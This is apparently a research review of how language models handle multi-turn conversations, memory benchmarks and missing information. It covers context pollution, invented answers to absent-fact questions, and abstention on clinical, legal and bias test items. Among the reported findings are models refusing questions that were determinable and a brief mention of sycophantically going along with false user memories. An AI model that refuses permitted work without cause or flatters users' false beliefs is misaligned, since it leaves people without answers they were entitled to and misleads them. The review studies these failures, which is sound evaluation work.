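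Newer models still do worse in sharded conversations, where the instructions come in pieces. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reran the six tasks with five models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, scoring only the final answer. Scores fell by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 had the highest score with full instructions but not the smallest loss. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found the same kind of loss in question answering, with and without a system that looks up relevant documents. Llama-3.3-70B's 5.1-point lead over Gemma on complete questions disappeared when the questions came in pieces.

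### Taking the replies out

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of the model's earlier replies more directly by replacing each one with the placeholder "[Response provided]" and keeping all the user's messages. On the sharded arithmetic problems, this recovered some of the lost accuracy. In some of the recovered cases, the model had invented a detail in an early reply and carried it through to the final answer.

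In 350 real conversations, the same change made answers modestly worse, according to a model judge. Replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary worked better, and three of the four models answered about as well as they did with the full replies. But most of these comparisons don't quite test whether models rely on their own words, because other models wrote the earlier replies in the original chats. When Huang and colleagues put each model's own replies in the history instead, removing them often made little difference.

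They also looked for *context pollution*, their term for errors that had spread from earlier replies. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as judge, found it in 14.3% of 729 replies by GPT-5.2. The most common kind was sticking to the content or style of an earlier answer after the user had asked for something else.

To check whether the length of the conversation caused the errors, they took the 96 replies in the three most common categories and replaced the earlier assistant turns with equally long passages from Wikipedia or unrelated code. GPT-5.2 then answered again, and the judge found no pollution in any of the 96. This result was close to guaranteed, because a model can't repeat a false claim from an earlier reply once that reply is gone. Some of the errors might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the original history, which this check didn't test.

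In a larger experiment, Li and colleagues took 2,973 finished sharded conversations, replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the last reply again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. That gain of 0.027 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.041) is about a seventh of the average drop in score from full to sharded conversations.

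The average change was small, but it combines large gains and large losses. Scores rose by 0.223 for calls to other software but fell by 0.133 for code, perhaps because the deleted replies contained programs that the user was still adding to. Four of the models improved, while DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149.

On the tasks with right-or-wrong answers, removing the model's earlier replies fixed 303 of 595 failures and broke 195 of 1,329 successes. A McNemar test would rule out an even split between the two, so the removal did more good than harm here. But it broke about two successes for every three failures it fixed, which would make it a poor general remedy.

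"Acknowledged" is also much shorter than a normal reply, so the gain might have come from the shorter conversation history. Li and colleagues tested this by repeating the word until each replacement had as many words as the original. In 264 conversations, the gain was 0.068 with the long version and 0.069 with the short one. Length in words evidently wasn't the reason, although a long run of one repeated word is unusual in a conversation and may have effects of its own.

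### Why rescued failures look so impressive

Li and colleagues next selected 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than with the full instruction. They replaced one reply at a time with "Acknowledged" and each time had the model write all its later replies again. In 151 of the 237 conversations (63.7%), at least one of these replacements raised the final score.

This doesn't show that a bad reply caused 63.7% of the failures. Answers can change by chance between runs, so if a tester reruns only the failures, some will succeed even if the edit does nothing. On right-or-wrong tasks, no losses will offset these gains, because an answer that is already wrong can't get worse.

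Trying several replacements per conversation adds to the problem. Li and colleagues had about six for each one. Suppose that simply rerunning a conversation has a 15% chance of fixing it. If the reruns are independent, the chance that at least one of six succeeds is

1 − 0.85⁶ = 62%

which is almost the figure they found. The real chance may be lower than 15%, but the example shows why the 63.7% needs a control. Li and colleagues' own repeats confirm that luck matters. They took the largest effect from each of 60 conversations and ran it twice more with randomness set to zero. Only 43 of the 60 gave the same kind of result all three times.

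The control is an *unedited replay*, in which the model keeps its original reply at the chosen turn but rewrites all the later ones, as it does in the edited version. Any difference between the two must come from the edit or from chance, and chance should favour neither. On 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, editing beat the unedited replay by an average of 0.085 (95% interval 0.027 to 0.154). Of 219 replacements, 57 helped, 35 did harm and 127 made no difference.

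So some earlier replies did cause later failures, at least for this model. The size of the benefit applies only to conversations like these, which had already gone wrong. Replacing all the earlier replies in the same 40 conversations improved on an unedited replay by 0.358, more than ten times the average gain across all 2,973 conversations.

The benefit of replacing a reply had almost no correlation with its distance from the final question, so software that dropped the oldest replies would remove useful ones along with harmful ones. Huang and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide at each turn whether the model needed its earlier replies. With the classifier, the model kept over 99% of its full-history performance, but the text shrank by only 13%.

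### Short arithmetic and 100-turn records

Şenol's *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* found larger losses in a paired comparison on 48 of the sharded arithmetic tasks. In one version the model saw the user's messages and its own replies, and in the other only the user's messages. The table shows how many final answers were right.

| Model | With its replies | Without its replies | Loss |
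|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33 of 48 | 43 of 48 | 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 of 48 | 17 of 48 | 0.29 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 41 of 48 | 46 of 48 | 0.10 |

The losses for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B were statistically significant. Llama-4 Scout's loss was not, but its two results differed on only seven tasks, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

Surprisingly, Mistral-7B tended to abstain when it should have answered, rather than answer too early. Every reply had to end with either a number or a statement that the model needed more information. After several turns of ending with that statement, Mistral-7B tended to repeat it at the last turn, when it had all the information. Relying on earlier replies can therefore cause unnecessary abstentions as well as premature answers.

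Li and colleagues found that removing earlier replies had only a small average effect on arithmetic tasks from the same source. Their models were mostly newer and larger, which may explain the difference. The required endings may also have made Şenol's models more likely to repeat themselves. It is therefore not safe to expect losses of 0.2 or 0.3 from other models or in ordinary chat.

A second experiment used *CDR-Stream*, a set of 100-turn dialogues in which the model must track a changing record, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses. One turn might report that 40 crates have arrived at a warehouse, and the next might ask how many are there now. A program works out the right answer at every turn. For GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, accuracy fell from about 0.6 over the first five turns to about 0.1 after turn 20.

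Harder questions can't explain the fall, because accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was still only 0.10 to 0.14 in dialogues where the questions stayed easy.

Şenol then replaced the history with a short summary of the current record, which the program had calculated correctly. Over turns 21 to 100, across all the dialogues, accuracy was between 0.65 and 0.71. This is an impressive remedy and would be practical wherever ordinary software can keep the record. It doesn't identify the cause, because the summary makes the input much shorter, removes the model's replies and supplies correct totals all at once. Without the summary, a model has to add up dozens of changes itself, which would be difficult even if it had never written a wrong reply. The experiment didn't include a version with only the user's messages, which would have shown how much the replies contributed.

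GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 0.61 in the first five turns to 0.08 in the last twenty, while the similarity between several replies to the same message rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Someone who asked again to check an answer would have seen much the same wording, whether or not the answer was right.

### An earlier answer can discourage abstention

A model that has already given a definite answer may be less likely to say later that the evidence is insufficient. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested this with four open models. They first asked difficult factual questions with no supporting material and kept each model's wrong answers. Then they asked again with passages to read. In one version, the history included an assistant turn that confidently stated the wrong answer. The other version used the same passages but left out that turn. The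 models had no search tools in this experiment.

Some of the passages were on the right topic but did not contain the answer, so abstaining was usually the best response. The confident turn lowered Gemma's abstention rate by 31.9 percentage points (95% interval 27.2 to 36.5), from roughly 71% to 39%. The drop was 6.7 points for both Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss. Nemotron's rate barely changed, but it almost never abstained even without that turn.

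When the earlier turn made Gemma stop abstaining, Gemma usually repeated the wrong answer from that turn. Without the earlier turn, it had abstained on 383 questions. With it, Gemma still abstained on 190 of these, repeated the wrong answer on 160, gave a different wrong answer on 31 and failed to finish on 2.

The wording of the earlier turn also mattered. With the same kind of passages, Gemma gave the old answer in 50.0% of responses when the earlier turn had stated it confidently, and in 30.9% when it had been presented as a best guess. This is a practical reason for a model to express doubt when it guesses, since the doubt stays in the history along with the answer.

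The confident turn usually had little effect when the passages contained the right answer. In that case, it lowered accuracy by no more than about 2 points for Qwen3.5, Gemma and gpt-oss, but by 16.1 points for Nemotron, from 73.2% to 57.2%.

Pagadala and colleagues chose to analyse abstention after seeing their main results, and they collected only one response per condition, so the exact figures need to be replicated. They also replayed only wrong answers. In ordinary use, many earlier answers are right, and repeating them would do no harm, although the repetition wouldn't be evidence that they were right.

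## Do models invent an answer when the fact was never mentioned?

Pagadala and colleagues replayed wrong answers about the outside world. Models can also be wrong about the conversation itself, when users ask about something they mistakenly think they mentioned. The model should reply that it isn't in the history. In published tests, models instead give a definite answer to from under a fifth to almost all of these questions, depending largely on how much of the history they are given.

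These questions mostly require the model to notice that one detail is absent. They need less judgment than the question about Dana or problems with missing premises, where the model has to work out whether the stated facts are enough.

### Building a question with no answer

The tester first chooses a topic and a detail to leave out, such as the user's new tent and its price, then writes several conversations about the topic that never mention the detail. In one, the user asks how to waterproof the tent. In another, the user asks whether it will fit in a 50-litre rucksack.

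Then the tester adds near misses. The user mentions that their brother Tom paid £240 for his tent (the same fact about another person), that their old tent cost £120 in 2019 (another date), and that they just spent £85 on a sleeping bag (a related purchase). In a new session, the user asks, "How much did I pay for my new tent?"

A correct response would be, "You haven't told me what the new tent cost. You did mention that Tom paid £240 for his." An easy mistake would be to answer, "You paid £240." A reply of £199, a price that appears nowhere in the history, would be just as wrong.

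Finally, the tester has to confirm that the detail is absent from the whole history, including the model's replies and any unrelated chats added for length. Searching for the price isn't enough, because other details can reveal it. If the user had said that the tent and the £85 sleeping bag came to £285 together, the model could work out that the tent cost £200. In *VoxMem*, a test with spoken conversations, Sethu, Holden and colleagues (2026) check each finished history for leaked answers, alternative answers, and any remaining way to work the answer out.

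Benchmarks differ in how tempting they make the wrong answer. *ConvoMem Benchmark* (Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong, 2025) has 75,336 questions, of which 14,910 ask about a fact the history never mentions. In one, the history says that John works in marketing and joined the company last March, and the user asks for his phone number. Nothing in that excerpt looks like a phone number, so a model that gives one has to make it up.

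ConvoMem's quality checks probably removed some of the questions more likely to make models invent an answer. Small models, such as GPT-4o-mini, had to get each question right repeatedly when given only the relevant conversations. For absent-fact questions, "I don't know" counted as right and any specific answer as wrong, so a question that led these models to invent an answer would have failed the check. The checks make the answer key more reliable, but they leave only questions that small models can handle when the history is short.

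*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) includes questions that ask about one person when the model has the relevant fact only about another. One of its 100 short essays describes Yuki Tanaka, who refuses shellfish because it gives her hives. The model is then asked whether Noah Brooks eats shellfish, and should reply that it has no information about him. Of the 300 questions, 52.3% ask about someone other than the person in the essay in this way, and the rest ask about the person in the essay.

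The names come from a pool of 30, so some must appear in more than one essay. If a memory system stores all the essays together, Noah Brooks could have an essay of his own, and "no information about him" would be false. The correct answer would then be only that the essays don't establish whether he eats shellfish.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) altered 30 of the 500 questions in *LongMemEval* to ask about something the user never mentioned. They mixed the relevant conversations with unrelated ones, for a total of about 115,000 tokens in one version and 1.5 million in another. A model that invented an answer to all 30 would lose only 6 percentage points from its overall score. A separate score for the 30 would be imprecise, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points for a model that got half of them right.

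*Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) introduces BEAM, a set of 100 artificial conversations of up to 10 million tokens, each with two questions about facts it is supposed never to mention. GPT-4.1-mini wrote these questions from the plan for each conversation, and a person then chose the valid ones. But a model that expands a plan into millions of words may add details that weren't in the plan. Nobody could read the longest conversations closely enough to check, so a few of the "absent" facts may be present.

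### The questions that most LoCoMo scores leave out

LoCoMo is the oldest of these benchmarks and the source of the user histories in OP-Bench. *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana et al., 2024) describes conversations that average 600 turns over up to 32 sessions. The public release has ten conversations and 1,986 questions. According to *MemMark* (2026), 446 of the questions are "adversarial", meaning unanswerable or misleading.

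Many researchers skip those 446 questions. *Mem0* (2025), which introduced the memory system of that name, left them out on the grounds that they had no ground-truth answers, although it also says the expected behaviour is to recognise them as unanswerable. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) left them out because most of the systems it compared did not support them. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (October 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on only the other 1,540 questions and called this the standard protocol.

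A high LoCoMo score therefore often shows that a system can recall what people said, but not whether it invents facts they never mentioned. This omission favours systems that always produce an answer.

### Full history or retrieved extracts

BEAM compares two ways of giving a model the conversation history. In one, the model reads the full text, or as much as fits. In the other, software retrieves the five exchanges most similar to the question, and the model reads only those. The table shows scores out of 100 on the absent-fact questions, where higher means more appropriate abstention.

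| Model | Full text, 100K tokens | Retrieved, 100K | Full text, 1M | Retrieved, 1M | Full text, 10M | Retrieved, 10M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.0 | 65.0 | 34.2 | 65.0 | 25.0 | 60.0 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 20.0 | 80.0 | 22.1 | 74.2 | 5.0 | 70.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.0 | 80.0 | 64.2 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 47.5 | 80.0 | 49.2 | 77.8 | 45.0 | 65.0 |

Retrieval raised the average score from 44 to 76 at 100,000 tokens and from 42 to 73 at a million. This may be because a long history about one person's life contains many more near misses than five retrieved exchanges do. The prompt's wording may also have helped, because the retrieval condition had its own answering prompt, while the full-text condition put the question after the conversation.

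Conversation length mattered much less, at least up to a million tokens. The comparison is rough because each length has different conversations and questions. The 10-million-token scores are even rougher because they appear to come from only 20 questions, and no model could read the whole conversation, so the "full text" was just the most recent part.

Retrieval can also leave out facts that the user did mention. At 100,000 tokens, it lowered Llama-4-Maverick's score for recalling stated facts from 51.0 to 39.2, so the model probably abstained more often partly because it was given less of the conversation. But at a million tokens, retrieval did more than make GPT-4.1-nano abstain more often, raising its score from 15.3 to 39.9 on stated facts and from 49.2 to 77.8 on absent ones.

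Tavakoli and colleagues' memory system, LIGHT, adds recent turns and a running set of notes to the retrieved exchanges. At 100,000 tokens, it raised the four models' average on stated facts from 36 with plain retrieval to 50, but their average on absent facts fell from 76 to 58. The extra material evidently helped models find real answers but also gave them more to draw on when making up false ones.

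Garg and colleagues saw a similar problem when they retrieved 20 memories instead of 5. The larger set included more facts about other people. GPT-5 mini, which generated the answers, sometimes wrote that it didn't remember the person in the question and then based its answer on someone else's habits. These errors were exceptions, since all four memory systems tested did well on the questions about the wrong person.

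The newest result on LoCoMo's neglected adversarial questions also suggests that showing the model less of the conversation helps. Huang, Li and Xie (2026), in *Compare Before You Pack*, trained a small model to compare 32 retrieved turns with one another and keep only those needed for the answer. This cut the text from about 22,000 tokens to about 700. Qwen3-8B declined to answer 57.4% of the adversarial questions when given the selected turns, compared with 22.7% when given the full conversation.

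The software always keeps at least two turns, so an empty selection can't explain this gain. With the same method, the model answered 75.6% of the 1,540 answerable questions correctly, so it wasn't refusing everything. But it still answered about 190 of the 446 questions it should have declined.

Qwen3-8B is a small model, and the four models in the BEAM table are old as of late 2026, so these rates are a poor guide to the strongest current models. The effect of retrieval is more likely to hold for those models than the exact rates are.

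### Abstaining because nothing was found

A memory system that retrieved nothing would score perfectly on questions about facts the user never mentioned. It would reply that it had no record of the tent's price, even if the user had mentioned the price ten times.

On BEAM's 10-million-token conversations, Gemini 2.0 Flash, given only the most recent text, scored 75 on absent facts but 7.5 on stated ones, probably because its input left out most of the conversation and it had little to answer from. Llama-4-Maverick also scored 7.5 on stated facts, but only 5 on absent ones. The two models were equally bad at finding information, but when they couldn't find it, Gemini apparently tended to decline to answer while Llama tended to answer anyway. Gemini's behavior is safer, but neither model distinguished absent facts from facts it had missed.

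Weak memory systems can benefit in the same way. Pakhomov and colleagues tested questions whose answers depended on six separate messages, after a history of 300 conversations. Accuracy was about 83% with the full text and 25% with Mem0. If Mem0 missed related messages that don't contain the answer as often as it missed real evidence, it would seem cautious on questions about facts that were never mentioned.

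Sethu and colleagues made each absent-fact question from an answerable one by removing or neutralising the evidence and leaving the rest of the history unchanged. In a spoken conversation, they could keep the words and remove only a cue such as a hesitant tone or the sound of traffic. They did this for 130 of their 799 questions and tested 15 models that take audio as input, including Gemini 3.8 Flash.

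With histories of about ten minutes, the models correctly abstained on 19.9% of questions about what someone had said and 34.3% of questions about how they had said it. When the evidence was present, they answered only 3% to 27% of the questions about tone of voice correctly, depending on the task, compared with 42% to 45% of those about words. They abstained more often on the kind of evidence they were worse at using, which suggests that many of the correct abstentions were for the wrong reason and that the higher rate for tone doesn't reflect better judgment.

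A stricter score would give credit only for both halves of a pair:

pair score = questions answered correctly with the fact and declined without it / all questions

This score can't exceed the lower of the two separate rates. A system that retrieves nothing gets 0, and so does one that always invents an answer. If BEAM's questions came in such pairs, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 75 and 7.5, could get a pair score of at most 7.5. In the tent example, the second half of the pair would be the same history with one added remark, "The new tent was £199."

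Unlike abstention precision and recall, a pair score shows whether the particular missing fact made the difference.

### Grading a refusal

Word overlap is a poor way to grade these replies. Suppose the reference answer is "no information available". The reply "You never told me" is correct but shares no words with the reference, so its F1 is 0. The reply "Available information suggests £240" is wrong, but two of its four words appear among the reference's three, so

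F1 = 2 × 2 / (4 + 3) = 0.57

*Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (2025) reports that LoCoMo scores a reply to an adversarial question 1 if it contains "no information available" and 0 otherwise. This rule correctly gives the false reply above a 0, but it also gives 0 to "You never told me" and 1 to "No information available, but probably £240". A model's score could therefore rise just because the prompt specified which phrase to use.

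Model judges handle different wordings better, though they make more mistakes on refusals than on most factual answers. Wu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grades with those of experts. On the absent-fact questions, GPT-4o correctly graded 29 of 30 of its own replies and 27 of 30 of Llama 3.1 8B's. Three errors in the same direction would move a score on 30 questions by 10 percentage points.

The judge also needs a clear definition of failure. Suppose that out of 100 replies to questions like the one about the tent, 45 refuse to answer, 40 repeat the trap answer of £240, and 15 invent some other price. A judge that looks only for the trap answer would pass 60 replies instead of 45. ConvoMem's validation rule avoids this by treating any specific answer as a failure. A judge may also have to consider the reason for a refusal. VoxMem marks a refusal as wrong if the model says it lacks the ability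 to answer, because such a reply doesn't show whether the model noticed the missing evidence.

Some questions contain a false premise. If the user had said that the new tent was a birthday present, the question "How much did I pay for my new tent?" would conflict with the history. A good reply would point out that the tent was a present rather than just say "I don't know". In the original example, nobody had mentioned a present, so a model that replied "You didn't pay anything" would be inventing an answer.

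Wu and colleagues call their 30 altered questions "false premise" questions, but define the task as recognising information that the user never mentioned, with "I don't know" as the expected answer. That definition fits a question about a price the user never gave better than a question based on a mistaken belief.

Invention and sycophancy can be hard to separate. If the user asks what they paid for a kayak that has never come up, the history doesn't show whether they own one. The model should reply that they haven't mentioned a kayak. Naming a price would be an invention, and going along with the supposed memory could be the kind of sycophancy that OP-Bench tests for. Telling the user that they have no kayak would also go beyond the evidence.

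## Can models tell when partial information settles a question?

A model that notices a missing detail also has to work out whether that detail could change the answer, and often it couldn't. Suppose a user writes, "Delivery is free on orders of £50 or more. I've picked two lamps at £30 each and a rug, but I forget what the rug costs. Will I have to pay for delivery?" The lamps alone come to £60, so delivery is free whatever the rug costs. If the user had picked only one lamp, the answer would depend on the rug's price, and the model should ask about it.

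The question about two lamps is determinable even though a price is missing. Many abstention tests contain no questions like it. Their questions either include everything needed or lack something essential, so a model could get full marks by abstaining whenever it noticed a gap. That model would also refuse to answer the question about two lamps. A fair test should include both determinable questions with gaps and underdetermined ones, and score them separately.

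### Three patients

Medical risk scores make such questions easy to write, because a fixed rule turns the facts into a decision. CHADS2, for example, estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for a previous stroke or mini-stroke. A total of two or more means high risk.

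When some facts are missing, the lowest possible score, S_min, assumes that the missing items add nothing. The highest, S_max, assumes that they all add their full points. With a threshold of T, a case is

determinable if S_min ≥ T or S_max < T

underdetermined if S_min < T ≤ S_max

The table applies this to three patients. Any risk factor not listed for a patient is absent.

| Patient | Present | Unknown | Possible scores | High risk? |
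|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Heart failure, high blood pressure | Diabetes | 2 or 3 | Yes |
| B | None | Diabetes | 0 or 1 | No |
| C | Heart failure | Previous stroke | 1 or 3 | Not settled |

To answer correctly, a model has to check whether the missing points could take a patient's total across the threshold. It can't rely on counting unknowns, because each patient has exactly one.

The rule doesn't depend on how likely each possibility is. If only one in ten patients like C had had a stroke, "not high risk" would be right 90% of the time, but the case would still be underdetermined. A careful reply would say that high risk is unlikely but that a previous stroke would change the answer.

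### ClinDet-Bench

*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) contains 94 short cases based on 16 scoring systems of this kind. Of these cases, 32 are complete, 30 are incomplete but determinable, and 32 are underdetermined. For each case, a model had to choose between "Met", "Not met" and "Unable to determine". The researchers tested each of eight models only on the scoring systems it had first explained correctly, so not knowing the rules can't explain many of the errors.

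With complete information, accuracy was between 93% and 100%. The next table shows accuracy on the incomplete cases. The basic prompt asks only for a judgment, and the step-by-step prompt tells the model to reason first. The cautious prompt adds that the user will be imprisoned and fined if the model makes mistakes, so the model should choose "Unable to determine" if unsure.

| Model | Determinable, basic | Determinable, cautious | Underdetermined, basic | Underdetermined, step by step | Underdetermined, cautious |
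|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 85% | 11% | 57% | 57% |
| o3-pro | 97% | 97% | 34% | 38% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 86% | 57% | 60% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% | 43% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 93% | 57% | 60% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 62% | 64% | 73% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89% | 89% | 32% | 36% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 72% | 62% | 73% | 69% |

The models answered too soon far more often than they abstained unnecessarily. But each percentage for underdetermined cases is based on only 22 to 32 of them. GPT-5.2's 11% is 3 out of 28. Gemini 3 Pro's 43% is 13 out of 30, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 27% to 61%, so the test can't show whether Gemini 3 Pro is really worse than Claude Opus 4.5.

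Across the 24 combinations of model and prompt, those more accurate on underdetermined cases tended to be less accurate on determinable ones, with a rank correlation of −0.45. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that models adjust how readily they abstain overall instead of judging each case on its merits. They add that reducing premature answers "inevitably" increases needless abstention.

The paper's results don't support the word "inevitably". With the eight models' answers pooled, the step-by-step prompt raised accuracy from 44% to 55% on underdetermined cases and from 89% to 90% on determinable ones. The cautious prompt raised accuracy on underdetermined cases to 64% but lowered it to 86% on determinable ones. That was 44 more correct abstentions than with the basic prompt and only 5 fewer correct answers, mostly from Llama 4 Maverick. The negative correlation therefore seems to come largely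 from differences among just eight models.

Asking a model to check its own work didn't help. With the basic prompt, o3-pro rated all 32 of its answers to underdetermined cases as correct, but only 11 were.

### How the models went wrong

A physician read the reasoning behind the 125 errors that the models made with the step-by-step prompt. (The paper counts these out of 333 answers, but its case numbers add up to 666.) In 102 of the errors, or 81.6%, the model had assumed a plausible value for something missing. This percentage is less informative than it looks because the accuracy figures imply that 102 of the 125 errors were on underdetermined cases, where a definite answer almost always requires such an assumption.

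In one example, Gemini 3 Pro received a case of acute pancreatitis with four of eight criteria missing and the other four normal. Three abnormal criteria would make the case severe. The model worked out that at least three of the four missing results would have to be abnormal, judged this unlikely, and answered "Not met". Its reasoning would have supported "probably not severe", but the test didn't offer that option.

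GPT-5.2 made the opposite error with a newborn's Apgar score, a quick measure of health. The known items added up to 7, which is already in the normal range, and the missing item could only add points. GPT-5.2 still answered that it couldn't determine the result because one item was missing.

Some of the assumptions are also more reasonable than the scoring allows. One underdetermined case describes a 65-year-old man with palpitations and atrial fibrillation but omits his medical history. A reader might take a doctor's silence about strokes to mean he hadn't had any. Watanabe and colleagues treat every unmentioned item as unknown, and they didn't test people because they took human accuracy to be 100% in theory. Listing the missing items as "not recorded" would show how many errors come from this difference in interpretation.

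### Extra facts can make an open case look settled

ClinDet-Bench has another weakness, which the same group later pointed out. Its incomplete cases came from removing facts from complete ones, so the underdetermined cases generally contain fewer facts. A model could do fairly well by abstaining whenever a case contained few facts.

To remove this clue, *When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) gave models 120 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair had the same number of missing items, but only one case was determinable, and the model had to say which. Random guessing would be wrong half the time. GPT-5.5, a newer model than any in ClinDet-Bench, was wrong on 34% of the pairs without reasoning and on 2 of the 120 with maximum reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5's error rate fell from 43% to 13%.

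The researchers then added one more relevant fact to one of the two cases, chosen so that it didn't change which case was determinable. They measured

attraction = error rate with the fact in the underdetermined case − error rate with the fact in the determinable case

Attraction is positive if a model tends to pick whichever case has the extra fact. GPT-5.5 without reasoning had error rates of 52.5% and 23.3%, for an attraction of about 29 points. Claude Opus 4.5 had an attraction of about 19 points even with high reasoning. GPT-5.5 with maximum reasoning had an attraction of 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

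An irrelevant sentence of the same length had the opposite effect. Without reasoning, all five models tended to avoid the case that contained it, and reasoning removed most of this tendency. So relevant facts, rather than added length, lead a model to judge that it has enough information, even when those facts leave the answer open, as the clues about Dana do.

It's uncertain how far this extends to real conversations. The cases averaged only 41 tokens and arrived all at once. The models were also told to identify which case had enough information, whereas a user who asks an underdetermined question normally expects an answer and doesn't ask whether one is possible.

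### A missing option is not a missing fact

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) reports a clinical test of missing information that changes the answer options instead of removing information. It replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" in 500 multiple-choice questions based on Indian medical entrance exams. GPT-4o chose this option for 38.2% of the questions, GPT-5 for 19.2% and Llama-3-8B for 15.6%.

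But the questions still contained all their original facts. A model that works out the right diagnosis but can't find it on the list has enough information, so the supposedly correct option is false. "None of the above" would be accurate, and models might choose it more often.

GPT-5 also looks better than GPT-4o when confidence is taken into account. It picked a wrong option more often, but it did so with high confidence on only 18.6% of the questions, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o.

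In another experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues left the questions and options intact but warned the models that some details might be missing. Accuracy and confidence barely changed, which they interpret as a failure to respond to uncertainty. This criticism seems wrong for GPT-5, which was right 82% to 84% of the time and reported about 80% confidence. The warning removed no facts, so the questions could be answered just as well as before, and GPT-5 had little reason to become less confident.

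### Why did the worker leave?

Officials who handle unemployment claims often face a question like the one about Dana, because a worker's right to benefits can depend on how and why the job ended. For *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) worked with Colorado's labour department to write 250 questions about such claims. In 56% of the questions, they left out one to four facts that an official would need. The models also received the relevant laws and official guidance.

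The table shows accuracy with a basic prompt and with detailed instructions, which told the models to check every legal requirement and to answer "Inconclusive" if a critical fact was missing.

| Model | Complete, basic | Incomplete, basic | Complete, detailed | Incomplete, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |

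The models scored low with the basic prompt partly because it told them to "provide clear determination". Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 94 of 139 incomplete claims, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact. A real claimant could lose income because of such an error.

Detailed instructions made GPT 5.2 too cautious, but they lowered Gemini 3's score on complete cases by only 2 points and didn't lower Claude Sonnet 4.5's. As in ClinDet-Bench, improving abstention didn't always make answers worse.

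The best results came from splitting the work into steps. One step lists what the law requires, another matches each requirement to the facts, and a third checks whether any remaining gap could change the outcome. This third step is the legal equivalent of comparing S_min and S_max with the threshold. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing every step, accuracy was 89% on both complete and incomplete cases. When a single step did all three jobs, accuracy on incomplete cases fell to 75%. Afane and colleagues don't give a separate score for claims where a fact is missing but can't affect the outcome, so it's unclear how well the method handles those.

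### When a stereotype fills the gap

In the medical cases, models often filled in missing information with whatever was most common. BBQ, a social bias test included in NoisyBench, checks whether they fill it in with a stereotype.

In a typical BBQ question, a model reads about two people from different social groups and is asked which of them did something. For example, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a taxi on a phone, and the question is who was struggling with the phone. The text doesn't include this information, so the right answer is that it's impossible to know. A model that answers "the grandfather" is relying on a stereotype about age.

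Each ambiguous question has a second version that adds the missing fact, such as that the grandson struggled while the grandfather booked the ride. A model that always said "unknown" or always followed the stereotype would fail this version. BBQ also asks the reverse question, who was comfortable with the phone, to expose models that name the grandfather only because the text mentions him first.

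Wrong answers to ambiguous questions can also show whether a model relies on stereotypes. Suppose a model names somebody 20 times when it should have said "unknown". If its guesses are unrelated to stereotypes, about 10 of them should match the stereotype. If 18 do, the model is probably using the stereotype as evidence. A plain abstention score would be the same in both cases.

### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning

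BBQ is also part of AbstentionBench, the broadest survey of this ability. Kirichenko and colleagues collected more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and sorted them into six groups: questions that have no known answer, rest on a false premise, ask about recent events, depend on personal opinion, leave out necessary facts, or don't make clear what the user wants.

In a 2025 test, 20 models abstained almost perfectly on some datasets and almost never on others. Model size made little difference, with Llama models of 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters scoring similarly on average.

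For mathematics and science, the researchers made questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. The question about jars would become "How many jars is that?" This gap should be much easier to notice than one missing number, but models often invented the missing facts and answered.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were trained from. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions but didn't improve its abstention, and on one dataset made it worse.

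Training may be a cause. A study of Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy after each training stage, found that the model got worse at abstaining after the stage that rewarded answers a program could check. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing.

These results seem to conflict with those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which made far fewer errors with reasoning than without it. But Kirichenko and colleagues compared models before and after reasoning training, while Watanabe and colleagues turned reasoning on and off in the same model. Watanabe and colleagues also told the model to judge whether the information was enough, whereas AbstentionBench gives no such instruction. Reasoning can evidently help with that judgment, but reasoning training can also make a model more likely to answer.

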